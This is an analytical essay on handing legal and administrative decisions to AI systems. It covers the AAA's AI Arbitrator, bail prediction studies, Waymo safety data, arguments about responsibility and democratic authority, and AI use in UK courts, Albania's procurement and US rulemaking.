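### An AI that drafts arbitration awards

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court, and courts will normally enforce the decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced on 3 November 2025 that an AI system was available for construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone. Both parties must opt in. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes the system as the first tool from a major arbitration body that generates awards.

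The system learned from more than 1,500 of the American Arbitration Association's past construction awards and from examples labelled by experts, according to the Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, helped build it. Past awards contain experienced arbitrators' mistakes as well as their reasoning. Omer Er, a New York lawyer, warns in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* that training on them could entrench old biases and suppress legal arguments absent from the earlier cases.

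Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500, and the other side has ten business days to agree and respond. The two sides then file their arguments and evidence in turn. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties can correct or comment on the summaries. The AI also selects, from the Association's list, the human arbitrator who will check its work. If a party objects to the arbitrator on grounds such as bias, the AI picks a replacement.

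Before the AI drafts an award, the human arbitrator reads its case summary with the parties' comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The AI then analyses the issues and drafts the award, which may include damages and lawyers' fees. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and nothing binds the parties until the arbitrator signs. The rules normally require the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, so the legal analysis, the draft and the human review must all fit into that time.

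Formally this is stage 2, but it is less clear who holds real authority. The rules call the AI's output a "preliminary decision". The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) described the human as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision, and the 2026 version adds "revising as needed". The addition makes the arbitrator's formal power clearer but does not specify how closely she must review the decision. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* complains that the Association has published no firm guidance on this.

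Pay may also limit the review. The $2,500 fee covers both the Association's administration and the arbitrator's compensation. If an arbitrator received half of it and valued her time at $400 an hour, her share would cover about three hours of work.

The Association aims for the AI to match what a human arbitrator would decide in 75–85% of cases, according to Hinckley Allen's *AI Arbitrator Is Paving the Way for the Future of Dispute Resolution*. At that rate, an arbitrator deciding without the AI's draft would reach a different result in 15–25% of cases. If arbitrators changed the outcome of only 2% of drafts, that would suggest they were deferring to the AI. The comparison is rough, because two human arbitrators would sometimes disagree as well. Hinckley Allen reports that the Association monitors where arbitrators intervene, so it should be able to make the comparison.

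The parties see the summaries but not the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. A builder who loses therefore can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

### The value limit, the cases and the courts

Hinckley Allen says the amount in dispute cannot exceed $25,000, but neither version of the Association's rules mentions a limit, and nor does its product page. The launch statement said "higher value claims" would be added later, which implies a limit at the start, and the rules let the Association remove any case that does not fit the platform. The $25,000 limit therefore looks like an administrative practice, and the Association could raise it without amending its rules. The fee is 10% of a $25,000 claim but half of a $5,000 one, which makes very small claims unattractive.

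As of March 2026 the AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association gives no later count of awards on its product page, but it reports "early results" of disputes resolved 20–25% faster and at least 35% more cheaply. The Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to testing, so they are weak evidence about real disputes.

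Akin's *International Arbitration* reports a more ambitious projection that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40–50%. The actual time depends heavily on the parties. If they used every filing deadline in full, a case would take nine weeks plus the time for feedback.

No court had tested the awards when Hinckley Allen wrote in 2026, and no court seems to have ruled on one since. Under federal law, a losing party could challenge an award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding her powers. Er expects some losing parties to argue that the human arbitrator improperly delegated the decision to the AI, which would be hard to prove without having seen the draft. The parties can agree in advance to allow an appeal to three arbitrators. Otherwise, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

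A small award can also affect much larger claims. Hinckley Allen points out that courts sometimes treat an arbitrator's findings as settled in later disputes between the same parties. If an arbitrator deciding a dispute over a $20,000 invoice found that a subcontractor's concrete was defective, the finding might count against the subcontractor in a later claim for millions. The firm also warns that builders may find AI arbitration clauses in contracts they cannot negotiate, which would make opting in less voluntary.

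### Whether one step led to the next

| System | Stage of delegation | Who decides on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Demolition, drilling, layout and earthmoving machines | None, because they only carry out tasks | The operator or site manager |
| Site cameras | Stage 1; stage 2 or 3 if alerts produce warnings or suspensions | The employer |
| Plan pre-checks in Los Angeles County | Stage 1 | The building official |
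| Instant solar permits in California | Stage 4 for approvals | The local authority |
| AI Arbitrator | Stage 2 | The human arbitrator |

Robots do not seem to have led the industry towards automated legal decisions, since there is little sign that the later systems depend on the earlier ones. Contractors bought the robots, while the plan-checking tools came from public authorities that wanted faster rebuilding and more solar power. Instant solar permits had reached stage 4 before the AI Arbitrator opened at stage 2.

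The Association started with construction for reasons unrelated to site robots. It described the field as "a high-volume area where efficiency and speed are essential", and it had a large stock of past awards for training. Construction disputes also involve a lot of document review and repetitive issues, according to the National Law Review.

Digital records are a more plausible link. The building model that guides a drilling robot can also supply measurements to a plan checker, and site photographs can become exhibits in a dispute that the parties argue on documents alone. The earlier systems may therefore have made the later ones easier to use without causing anyone to adopt them. Testing for a stronger effect would mean checking whether contractors who use robots agree to AI arbitration more often than similar contractors who don't, which would need many more cases.

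The causal link is much clearer within the American Arbitration Association, which says that the narrow construction launch let it test the system before moving to other industries and larger claims. The AI Arbitrator now also takes commercial cases. In March 2026 the Association announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator to give one party a non-binding prediction of how a dispute might end (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Competitors are building similar tools. ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian provider, launched a service in August in which an AI decides small disputes and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound.

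These extensions came before the AI Arbitrator had a long record of real cases. The Association had already said in September 2025, two months before the launch, that other industries and higher-value claims would follow in 2026.

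## The moral case for handing over decisions, and the objections

Suppliers usually promote tools like the AI Arbitrator for their speed and low cost. The moral argument for delegation goes further, because it implies that keeping a person in charge can be wrong. It has three premises:

1. A machine does a certain task with less harm than the people who do it now.
2. Keeping people in the task therefore causes avoidable harm.
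3. Anyone who causes avoidable harm needs a justification.

The argument therefore shifts the burden of proof from people who want to automate a task to people who want to keep a human doing it. It doesn't prove that society must hand the task over, because there may still be a good reason to keep the human. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state highway safety offices, makes a similar argument in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He complains that the public has expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

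### Consistency, access and sparing workers

People also often argue that AI would decide more consistently. Two judges can treat identical defendants differently, and the same judge may be harsher when tired. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) lists immunity to fatigue among the ways AI differs from people, and consistency and availability among its benefits. But applying a bad rule consistently repeats the same error. For example, a parking camera that never sees permits on dashboards makes the same mistake with every permit holder.

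The argument from access applies to people who can't get a human decision at all. Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's £800 deposit and a lawyer would charge £1,000 to recover it. A cheap automated tribunal could make mistakes and still leave the tenant better off. This is a strong reason to offer her one, but a weaker reason to take human judges away from people who already have them. A society that accepts the argument too readily may end up with software deciding cases for everyone except the rich.

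Sparing workers is a good reason to hand over harmful tasks, but authority doesn't always have to go with them. The robot jockey spared children without deciding anything. The task and the authority are harder to separate in content moderation, because somebody has to look at a violent image to judge it. Even there, a company could let software remove the obvious cases and pay a smaller, better-supported staff to decide the disputed ones.

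### The bail study

The best-known evidence that a machine could make a legal decision with less harm comes from bail. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In New York City, they base this on whether they expect the defendant to fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine learning model to make the same prediction from the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race. They then simulated jailing defendants in order of predicted risk.

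In one simulation, replacing judges' jailing decisions with a model's reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed. In another, it reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failing to appear in court.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so when the model recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, the records contain no outcome to check. Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem by using the fact that New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others.

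Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge 800. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 900, whose later behaviour is on record, so they don't have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. They then remove the 100 people the model rates as riskiest, as if those people had been jailed. That leaves 800 released, the same number as under the strict judge. If 80 of the strict judge's 800 miss court but only 60 of the model's 800 do, the model has made the better selection.

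This method can test whether the model picks the right extra people to jail, but not whether it should release people whom even lenient judges lock up. For the citywide simulations, the researchers therefore estimated the missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records, and checked how the results changed if jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested. The headline figures depend partly on an assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

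Judges may also care about things the model doesn't predict, such as violence or racial inequality. The simulated policy reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time. In the 2017 working paper of the same title, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and concluded that judges react to "noise" as if it were useful information. The best evidence for the argument from consistency is that this model did better than the judges themselves. It had no information about a defendant's manner or a judge's mood, so whatever judges picked up in the courtroom seems to have made their predictions worse on balance.

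Rambachan later analysed 758,027 New York bail decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. That figure is a share of judges, but Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* misreads it as meaning that algorithms would be 20% more accurate. Rambachan stresses that replacing judges would not necessarily be better, because the answer depends on what the justice system is for.

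Other risk scores have a weaker record. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used for more than a million defendants, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience, according to *Psychological AI*. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated an earlier experiment that had found this and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people on the three other datasets it tested. The gap was especially large when participants didn't learn immediately whether each prediction was right, which is closer to a judge's situation. The participants were members of the public, so neither result shows how the scores compare with judges.

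### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving offers much stronger evidence, because driverless cars are already on the road and their crashes can be compared with those of human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed comparison is by researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's federally required crash reports with police records for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places.

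The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these collisions involving an injury (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, reached a similar conclusion in a study that has not yet been peer-reviewed. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read every crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Over 100 million miles, that is a difference of 278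 crashes. Under the avoidable-harm argument, anyone who insists on human drivers for those miles has to justify the additional crashes.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Driverless car companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people fail to report about half of all crashes, so researchers have to correct for the difference. In San Francisco, an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo uses a benchmark of 7.47 on its safety website, almost six times as high, because it adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. The first adjustment raises the rate by a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the gap must come from geography and other choices. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on either benchmark, 76% fewer by the IIHS figures and 90% fewer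 by its own.

Both studies also depend on companies' written reports of their own crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify these reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the company's description in only seven.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Across several companies, Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the car was occupied, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Avoiding injuries because a car is empty is still a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

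Fatal crashes are too rare for either study to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without one, but cars with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of doing that.

The average human is also an easy standard to beat, since it includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this point in its title. Insurance claims partly answer the objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers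 of new cars with modern safety features. In 2022, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers also compared the company's software with a model of a sober, attentive driver by simulating reconstructed fatal crashes, but this doesn't show how often such drivers crash on real roads. After one of its cars hit a child in January 2026, Waymo said the impact was slower and less severe than an attentive driver's would have been, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

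The choice of comparison also matters for the second premise, because harm is avoidable only relative to the alternatives. A city could also prevent crashes with lower speed limits, better buses or cars that brake for an inattentive driver. Teoh and colleagues add that robotaxis might increase traffic. If the crash rate were 68% lower, total miles driven would have to more than triple to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely in most cities.

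### Who bears the remaining errors

Total harm can fall while some people are harmed more, and the evidence on cyclists shows how hard this is to rule out. Kusano and colleagues found significantly fewer injuries to cyclists, while the IIHS rate for crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers. The IIHS figure comes from only three crashes, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than for human drivers.

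Errors in bail decisions harm defendants who are jailed but would have come back to court, and victims of defendants who are released but should have stayed in jail. Human judges already distribute this harm unfairly. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to the disparate impact of judges' decisions. Machine learning doesn't automatically fix this unfairness. A sophisticated algorithm that economists tested on New York bail cases also discriminated against Black defendants, even though its training data did not include race.

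Showing a judge a score may shift the burden again. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment with invented cases. Risk information cut an affluent defendant's chance of jail from 59.5% to 44.4% but raised a poorer defendant's from 45.8% to 61.2%.

### One flaw in every car

Suppose each of 3,000 drivers has a one in 1,000 chance of making a certain mistake on any day. About three of them make it on a typical day. Now suppose 3,000 cars share a software flaw that is triggered one day in 1,000. The average is still three mistakes a day, but all 3,000 happen on the same day. One stopped car is a nuisance, but widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025 led Waymo's cars to stop in traffic and cause gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis* (2026).

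American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The Austin school district documented 19 violations. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

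A flaw shared by every copy of an AI system can also be fixed in every copy at once. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that after an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road in April 2026, the company restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day. Human drivers could not all be retrained that quickly. Shared flaws are therefore less worrying where mistakes are quickly visible. But if a bail model overrated the risk of, say, young men without a fixed address, they would be jailed in every courtroom that used it, and once they were in jail nobody could see that the prediction was wrong.

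### What the numbers leave out

The avoidable-harm argument is more convincing for driving than for bail, even leaving aside that the data on driving are better. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, so crash rates measure most of what people want from a driver, whereas missed hearings measure much less of what they want from a judge. A single parent can lose her job after a week in jail, for example, and a model that predicts only whether she'll appear in court doesn't account for that. Some people also think it is wrong to jail an unconvicted person because of statistics about others, however good the statistics are.

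### Who is to blame when a machine does harm

Some objections remain even if the machine is more accurate. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised one in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that when a machine learns, its maker and operator may be unable to do either. It then seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine.

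Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the system could act unpredictably, the commander didn't choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish an aircraft. Sparrow argued that fighting a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, so armies should not use such weapons. His objection would hold even if the weapons reduced unlawful deaths, because nobody could fairly be held responsible for those that remained.

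The best reply is that people are responsible for choosing to use the machine, even if they can't predict each thing it does. A company that puts 3,000 driverless cars on the road knows they will injure somebody. It can accept liability in advance, much as employers pay for their staff's unforeseen mistakes. Human decisions also leave gaps in responsibility. A careful driver can kill a child who runs into the road without being to blame, and American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings.

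This reply works well for compensation and repairs, but less well for punishment. A car can't stand trial for criminal negligence, as Motor1 points out, and it would be unjust to convict an engineer who took every reasonable precaution. People may also use the machine to escape blame they deserve. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* warns that operators become complacent and pass responsibility to the system. A law could name a responsible official before the system goes into use. That official would need the power to change the system or switch it off, or she would be blamed for decisions she couldn't control.

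### Being judged by someone who can understand and answer

Suppose a defendant has missed two hearings, both times because her child was in hospital, and a model therefore estimates an 80% chance that she will miss court again. She may want to explain this to someone who knows what it is like to be afraid for a child, and who has to give her an answer. If a machine sends her to jail, she may feel wronged even if its prediction was sound.

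Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson develop a version of this claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), arguing that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A judge can imagine standing trial and could one day do so, but nobody can jail a model. Earp and colleagues note that AI systems probably have no conscious experience, in which case a model can't understand what jail is like in the way a person can, however accurate its judgments are.

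Aziz Huq gives a strong reply in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Human decision-makers are often biased and can't reliably explain their own choices, so he suggests that people might be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. If a system is well calibrated, then about 80% of the people it gives an 80% risk of missing court will miss it. Defendants get little understanding in a rushed bail hearing anyway. A language model could at least take in the mother's whole story and respond to it, though its stated reasons might not be what produced the result.

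Huq's reply is most convincing where stakes are low. Few drivers contesting a £60 parking fine need a human to understand them. For jail, a compromise similar to California's solar permits could let software release defendants by itself but allow only a judge to detain them. Everyone facing jail would then get a human hearing, and people the software released would lose nothing. Whether the law already guarantees a human judge is a separate question.

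### Who set the threshold

A bail model produces a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to justify jail. Suppose jailing one person who would have come back is as bad as *k* missed hearings. If the probability of missing court is *p*, then jail does less harm than release only when

*p* > *k*(1 − *p*), which means *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If wrongful jailing and wrongful release are equally bad, the threshold for jailing is 50%, and if wrongful jailing is four times as bad, it rises to 80%. Data cannot determine this ratio, *k*, because it depends on how much a society values liberty relative to orderly courts. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024), in *Code is law*, argue that judges who act on COMPAS predictions implicitly delegate such choices to private software. They found that its predictions favour jailing over release.

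Even if the company had chosen *k* wisely, nobody gave it the authority to choose. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argues more generally that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself entitle anyone to rule them. A brilliant doctor can't order strangers to take their medicine. Likewise, a court's power over a defendant comes from laws that citizens can change, and accuracy can't replace that legal authority.

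Supporters of automation can reply that a legislature could set the threshold *k* itself. Legislators could debate it, publish it and repeal it, which would be more democratic than leaving every judge to apply a private threshold that nobody can see. This seems right in principle, but it requires a public model and legislators who understand what they are voting on, and it doesn't justify a threshold introduced by a software update.

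### Why the argument can work like a ratchet

The avoidable-harm argument can make a handover hard to reverse, because it compares the machine with the people available at the time, and handing over the task leaves those people less skilled. Suppose officials get 10% of cases wrong and a machine gets 8% wrong, so the office hands over the work and stops training staff. Ten years later, circumstances have changed and the machine gets 12% wrong, but the remaining officials are so out of practice that they would get 15% wrong. By the same argument, the office should keep the machine, although it now makes more errors than the officials did at the start.

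Each improvement in an AI system lets it take on new tasks. Its success at earlier tasks also creates confidence that may not be justified for the new ones. The studies of Waymo's safety covered city streets and excluded freeways, so its record on city streets was weak evidence of how it would handle freeways.

Handing decisions to a model can also remove the evidence needed to check them. The bail study worked because judges disagreed. Lenient judges released people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and researchers could see what happened. If one model decided every case, everyone it rated too risky to release would be jailed, so no one could discover that those ratings were wrong.

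But the same premises can support taking a task back if people now do it with less harm, because keeping the machine would then cause avoidable harm and need a justification. Freeway driving is an example. In mid-2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that could enter closed construction zones, in some cases because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). After repeated incidents, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November, and the company stopped using freeways throughout the United States, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The regulator acted on the danger even though, according to Waymo, the incidents involving closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries.

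This reversal was comparatively easy. The errors were visible, a regulator had the power to act, and millions of people still knew how to drive on a freeway. An office that has automated its decisions may have none of these advantages unless it plans for them. It could, for example, keep sending a random 5% of cases to trained officials. With 10,000 cases a year and the original error rates of 10% for officials and 8% for the machine, this would cause about ten extra mistakes a year. If the machine's error rate later rose to 12% while the officials' stayed at 10%, the office would be able to see the change, and returning all the work to equally accurate people would prevent about 200 mistakes a year. The ten extra mistakes are avoidable harm, but the office could justify them because the arrangement keeps it able to reverse the automation.

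## Political and budgetary pressures to delegate

Budgets and politics often determine what an office hands over to AI systems, whatever the moral case for automation. An office that automated to save money will be tempted to cut the trained officials it pays to decide a random 5% of cases.

### A backlog and a limited budget

The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases at the end of June 2026, almost twice as many as in 2020 (Nation.Cymru's *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*). It completed 27,837 cases in the three months to June (Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice*, 2026). At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost nine months even if no new cases arrived. HeadTopics' *England Wales Court Backlog Hits Record High With Trials Delayed Past 2030* reports that 555 trials have provisional dates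 in 2030. The magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crime, had 380,230 open cases in June, 70% more than at the end of 2019 (Ministry of Justice's *Courts data*, 2026).

A backlog grows whenever more cases arrive than the courts finish. To pay for more hearings, the government raised funding for courts and tribunals from £2.538 billion to £2.785 billion for 2026/27 and lifted the limit on how many days the Crown Court can sit, according to Storey, in *David Lammy considering bringing AI to the courts*. It also planned to hold some trials without juries, but the justice secretary, Alex Norris, dropped the idea in October 2026 after strong opposition.

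AI is politically easier because it costs little and doesn't openly take a right away from anyone. In February 2026 Norris's predecessor, David Lammy, announced that courts would use AI to transcribe hearings, summarise judgments and help schedule cases, according to Legal Cheek's *Justice Sec Lammy unveils AI courts plan to tackle criminal case backlog* (2026). In June he also announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court (Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*, 2026). The ministry's AI unit received just over £12 million extra, according to Sud.ua's *У Британії розширять використання ШІ в судах для пришвидшення розгляду справ*. That is about a twentieth of the increase for courts and tribunals.

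Lammy said that automatic transcription had already saved probation staff more than 25,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 15 people. In court, if a judge spends a fifth of her time on paperwork and AI halves it, she can hear only about 11% more cases, provided there are enough courtrooms, barristers and jurors. The backlog fell in early 2026 for the first time since 2023, according to the Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026), but courts were still testing many of the AI tools then, so something else probably caused the fall. By June the backlog was back above its level at the end of 2025, which the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) puts at 80,203.

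None of these tools decides a case. But Sir Brian Leveson, the retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, suggested that courts could rely on AI summaries of witness statements when deciding how to manage a case. A judge who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told Storey that AI is no replacement for investment in court buildings and staff.

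A government can also create the staff shortage that makes automation look necessary. The US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced in April 2026 that it would automate a million hours of work a year, according to Asia Times. That is roughly the work of 500 full-time employees. The agency had already cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. After those employees left, nobody could easily compare the software's work with theirs.

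### When AI-drafted claims fill the courts

In November 2026 Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, argued that AI was already causing a "tsunami" of legal claims and that the courts might need AI to deal with it, according to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*. His colleague Lord Briggs had explained in May, in *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), that a free chatbot can turn a rambling grievance into a passable claim in seconds, while court staff and judges take far longer just to read it. The civil courts used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, which could have paid for more judges. The pandemic wiped it out, and Briggs doubts that taxpayers will pay for them instead.

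Suppose a court receives 1,000 claims a year and spends five hours on each, 5,000 hours in total. If people can then draft claims for free and the number rises to 1,500, the court will need 7,500 hours. Buying AI tools that cut the time per claim by a third would bring the total back to 5,000. But the court would then depend on the tools to keep up, and quicker decisions may attract still more claims.

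The evidence that AI is increasing caseloads is suggestive but weak. Guy and Tomlinson's *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (2026) examines applications for judicial review, in which a judge checks whether a public body acted lawfully. There were 3,647 in 2025 and 2,630 in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the 2026 total would be 44% higher than in 2025. The judge in charge of the court that hears these cases suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file them. But caseloads have risen and fallen for many reasons before, and the increase is less striking compared with the numbers of the mid-2010s. New single claims in employment tribunals rose by 28% in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), but judges there say the evidence that AI is making claims more complex is anecdotal.

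A chatbot can pad a legal argument or tidy it up, so AI may make a claim slower or quicker to read. Law Society president Brett Dixon complains that sixty rambling pages can now replace three written by a person, according to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told peers that many judges find AI-assisted submissions shorter and easier to follow, according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026).

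Some of the extra claims will also come from people with good cases who couldn't afford a lawyer, like the tenant trying to recover an £800 deposit. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, counts the increase as better access to justice in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), although he agrees that courts will need AI to process the claims.

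Courts have other ways to respond. The former justice secretary Robert Buckland wants judges to use the rules on legal costs to discourage weak AI-made claims, according to So's *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (2026). That might work in large cases, but in small claims the loser usually pays little of the winner's costs. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, has called for urgent work on guidance for people who use AI without a lawyer.

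A society facing more claims doesn't have to let machines decide them. AI could sort and summarise the files while judges made the decisions, and taxpayers could pay for more judges. Sales suggests low-value civil disputes as one possible area for experiments with AI decisions (Hilborne 2026, *Sales*), while Briggs thinks the public should decide whether machines may replace judges at all.

### Albania's AI minister

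Distrust of officials can make software attractive even where there is no backlog. A voter who thinks officials take bribes may prefer software, even if it makes mistakes, because nobody can bribe it.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services. He promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Diella, which appears on screen as a woman, then gave a speech to parliament.

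Legally, Diella is not a minister. Albania's constitution reserves the office for people eligible to sit in parliament, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he kept the formal authority.

Diella's practical role is also modest, and it does not seem to have awarded a tender. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on Albania's online portal for public services, where it helps people find services and obtain official documents. According to Asia Times, it runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. The article quotes the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj, who calls it "just a chatbot" and objects that the public doesn't know what data it relies on or who maintains it.

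In December 2025, the director and deputy director of the agency that developed Diella were under house arrest while prosecutors investigated allegations that they had rigged tenders. The allegations concern the agency's contracts, not Diella's answers, but they point to a weakness in Rama's promise, because the people who run an incorruptible machine can still be corrupt.

A corrupt official could also rig a tender before any bids reach the machine. Suppose a ministry wants a bridge and requires bidders to have built four bridges of exactly the same length. If only one company has done so, a machine that applies the requirements as written will choose it every time, and the contract will look cleaner than if an official had signed it. Publishing the requirements and the bids would make such rigging easier to spot. Ukraine's ProZorro procurement system has published both since 2016 without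 letting a machine award the contracts.

### Regulations drafted in minutes

American agencies have turned to language models to work faster. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on an AI tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. DOGE planned to use it to review about 200,000 federal regulations and find half to eliminate. DOGE claimed in a presentation that the housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. A housing official told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in places. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

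In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department regulates aircraft and gas pipelines, among other things, so a badly worded sentence in its rules can be dangerous. Staff were told in a presentation that Gemini could do 80–90% of the writing. The department's top lawyer said the rules only needed to be "good enough", not perfect, and wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days.

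A regulation changes what thousands of people must do, so issuing one is a legal power. The AI systems used for this are formally at stage 2, where they only recommend or draft. American law also deliberately slows the process by normally requiring an agency to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and give its reasons, whether it is issuing a rule or repealing one. If drafting falls from three months to 20 minutes but checking still takes three weeks, checking becomes the delay that managers want to shorten.

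Using AI to search for outdated rules is safer than using it to draft new ones. Staff rarely have time to look through thousands of pages for a rule about obsolete equipment. If the model wrongly flags a rule as outdated, a lawyer who reads the rule can reject the suggestion. That protection disappears if the lawyer has to approve 100 suggestions a day.

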